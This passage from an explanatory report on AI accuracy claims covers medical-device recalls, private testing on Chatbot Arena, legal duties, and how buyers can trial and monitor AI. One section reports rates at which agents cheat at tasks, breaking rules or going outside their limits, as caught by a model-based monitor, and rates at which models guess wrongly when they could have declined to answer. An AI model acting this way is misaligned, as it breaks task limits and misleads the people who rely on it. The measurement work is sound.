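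Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a clearer link between missing validation and recalls. Among 950 devices, those without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too soon. Larger companies may also sell more units, which gives more users the chance to notice a fault.

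Clearance also covers only a stated use, and advertisements sometimes go further. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance*, by Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, compares the two. Marketing was inconsistent with clearance for more than one in six radiology products, according to AuntMinnie's *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech*.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

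Companies that sell language models often quote their rank on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer the leader about 64% of the time.

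*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted several private versions of their own to the real site and found that even identical or nearly identical models could give a company an advantage.

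LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the study contained factual errors and that private testing was open to any developer. It argued that one company's decision to test more versions isn't unfair to the others, and that the simulation treated real differences between versions as luck.

Calculating how much luck raises the best of several scores partly supports LMArena. If ten versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, luck would raise the best score by about 15 points. For a gain of 100 points, the ten scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. With a reasonable number of votes, most of that spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters like each version.

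The practice still misleads buyers. A company that tries ten versions has ten chances to suit the site's voters, who may prefer a friendly style or a long answer to a correct one. Readers can't allow for this unless they know how many versions the company tried. The site could remove the part of the score due to luck by counting only votes cast after the company chose which model to release, and it could print the number of private versions beside the score.

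### Guessing and cheating by leading models

Models with similar headline scores can differ greatly in reliability. One useful measure is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have said that it didn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this, built for the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

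Gray Swan, a security start-up, uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat at tasks. Testers define cheating differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a similar check and counts any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's limits. It uses another language model to look for such actions, and treats the result as a minimum because that model may miss some.

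The guessing rates in the table come from two Artificial Analysis reports, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The cheating rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026).

| Model | Guessed when it couldn't answer correctly | Cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | – |
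| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest guessing rate of the four models in the first column and the lowest cheating rate of the five in the second, so calling it simply "reliable" or "unreliable" would be misleading. The guessing rate matters to a law firm that wants facts, while the cheating rate matters more to a software company that leaves agents to work alone.

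The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions, so a buyer also needs the model's accuracy to work out how often it is wrong. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest. It gives a wrong answer to about 18% of all questions. Another model that answers 50% correctly and guesses on half of the rest has a lower guessing rate but is wrong on 25% of all questions.

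Scores from different versions of a test aren't comparable either. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' combined scores fell although the models hadn't changed. The firm also compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions. They differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that developers raised their scores by training on the public questions.

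### Legal duties

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied the law against deceptive advertising to accuracy claims. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In an April 2025 complaint, the FTC said that independent testing had found the tool to be 53% accurate on general-purpose text, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The FTC also alleged that the model's training suited it only to academic writing, while Workado was selling it to people who wanted to check blog posts and web pages. The Federal Register notice (2025) describes the company's claim as covering all types of text. If the 98% figure was correct for academic writing, the claim was false only in its scope, and a customer could have discovered this by testing the model on a few hundred blog posts of known origin.

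The FTC's final order against Workado dates from 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI crackdown continues*. Workado may no longer advertise the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. The order binds only Workado and came after customers had bought the product, so it is a poor substitute for checking accuracy claims before purchase. However, it gives other sellers a reason to keep evidence for their figures.

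Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements in advance for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working life. The seller must state the system's accuracy, and how it is measured, in the instructions for use. The system must also cope as well as possible with errors and faults, and resist attempts to manipulate it, including with adversarial examples.

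These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date would normally apply to the X-ray classifier.

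Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so people can disagree about what is accurate enough. For buyers, its most useful requirement is probably that sellers state which measure of accuracy they used, which would make it harder to advertise "95%" without saying what it measures. Even then, the figure can come from tests at the seller's own hospital.

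### Questions for the seller

A hospital that is considering the X-ray classifier should put its questions in writing, and could make the answers part of the contract:

- What did you count as a correct answer, who decided, and did the model see any information that wouldn't be available when we need the prediction? Epic's first model shows how much depends on this.
- Which hospitals and dates did the test images come from, and did any of those hospitals supply training data?
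- How many ill and healthy patients were there, and how many of each did the model get right?
- How many versions did you test, and is the one on sale exactly the one that got this score?
- Which patients or images did you exclude?
- Which tests have you run but not published, and may we see them in confidence?
- On what kind of image does the model do worst?
- Will you tell us before you update the model, and can we keep the old version until we have tested the new one?

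If the seller refuses to answer, the hospital should treat the accuracy as unknown, though the refusal doesn't prove that the results are bad. A buyer of a language model should also ask which settings and tools produced the score, since the seller may have used a slower and more expensive setting than the buyer will.

### A trial on the buyer's own data

The safest trial is a silent one, like Mass General Brigham's, which runs the software on every eligible patient without showing doctors the output. Doctors who see the output may order more tests for the patients it flags and so find more illness among them, which makes the software look better than it is.

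The hospital should fix a minimum before the trial starts. Suppose the seller claims a sensitivity of 83%, and the hospital won't accept less than 75%. It wants two things from the trial: a classifier at 75% should almost never pass, and one that is as good as the seller claims should pass about 90% of the time. With $p_0$ for the minimum and $p_1$ for the claim, the number of ill patients it needs is about

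$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.28\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 protects the hospital against a lucky bad classifier, and the 1.28 protects the seller against an unlucky good one. Here

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.433 + 1.28 \times 0.376}{0.08}\right)^2 \approx 277$$

If 20% of the hospital's chest X-rays show pneumonia, it needs about 1,385 images, which take four weeks to collect at 50 a day. If only 2% show pneumonia, collecting enough images at that rate takes about nine months, and the hospital may prefer to use stored images from earlier years.

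The classifier passes if it detects at least 222 of the 277 cases, because the lower end of the Wilson interval is then above 75%. A classifier whose true sensitivity is 75% would pass about 3% of the time, and one whose true sensitivity is 80% would pass about half the time. The hospital can test specificity the same way. To check a claim of 98% against a minimum of 95%, it needs 409 healthy patients, and the trial would include about 1,100.

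The formula works for other products too. If a seller says that an agent completes 90% of office tasks and the buyer needs 80%, the trial requires 137 tasks. The tasks should come from the buyer's own files, so that they can't have been in the model's training data, and each should be a separate piece of work. Running 20 tasks seven times each would give much less information about how the agent performs on new tasks.

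The hospital should also record what its radiologists found without the software, since a classifier that finds 83% of pneumonia cases is of little use if the radiologists already find the same ones. The Michigan study's most useful figure was the 183 patients, because it showed how much the alerts could add to ordinary care.

### Monitoring after purchase

Data drift can make a model perform worse after a successful trial, even if nobody changes the model. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports a sudden rise in alerts from a sepsis model when the pandemic began. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the FDA thinks how staff use a system and fit it into their work can also affect its performance.

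Counting alerts is the easiest form of monitoring, because it needs no diagnoses. Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 98% reads 350 X-rays a week, and 20% of the patients are ill. It should flag about 64 images a week, with a standard deviation of 7.2. A count below 42 or above 85 is more than three standard deviations from the expected number and is worth investigating. The cause may be a new scanner, a software fault or a real outbreak.

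A serious decline may not show up in the count, though. If sensitivity fell from 83% to 73%, the classifier would flag only seven fewer images a week, which is well within the normal range. The hospital also needs to compare the classifier's answers with confirmed diagnoses. With 200 confirmed cases of pneumonia, it can measure sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points. It should find those cases through later tests and treatment as well as from flagged images, or it will leave out those that both the classifier and the radiologist missed.

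The hospital should agree in advance on how to respond to a bad result, such as by changing the threshold, having the seller repair the classifier or switching it off. It should also repeat the silent trial before accepting any update.
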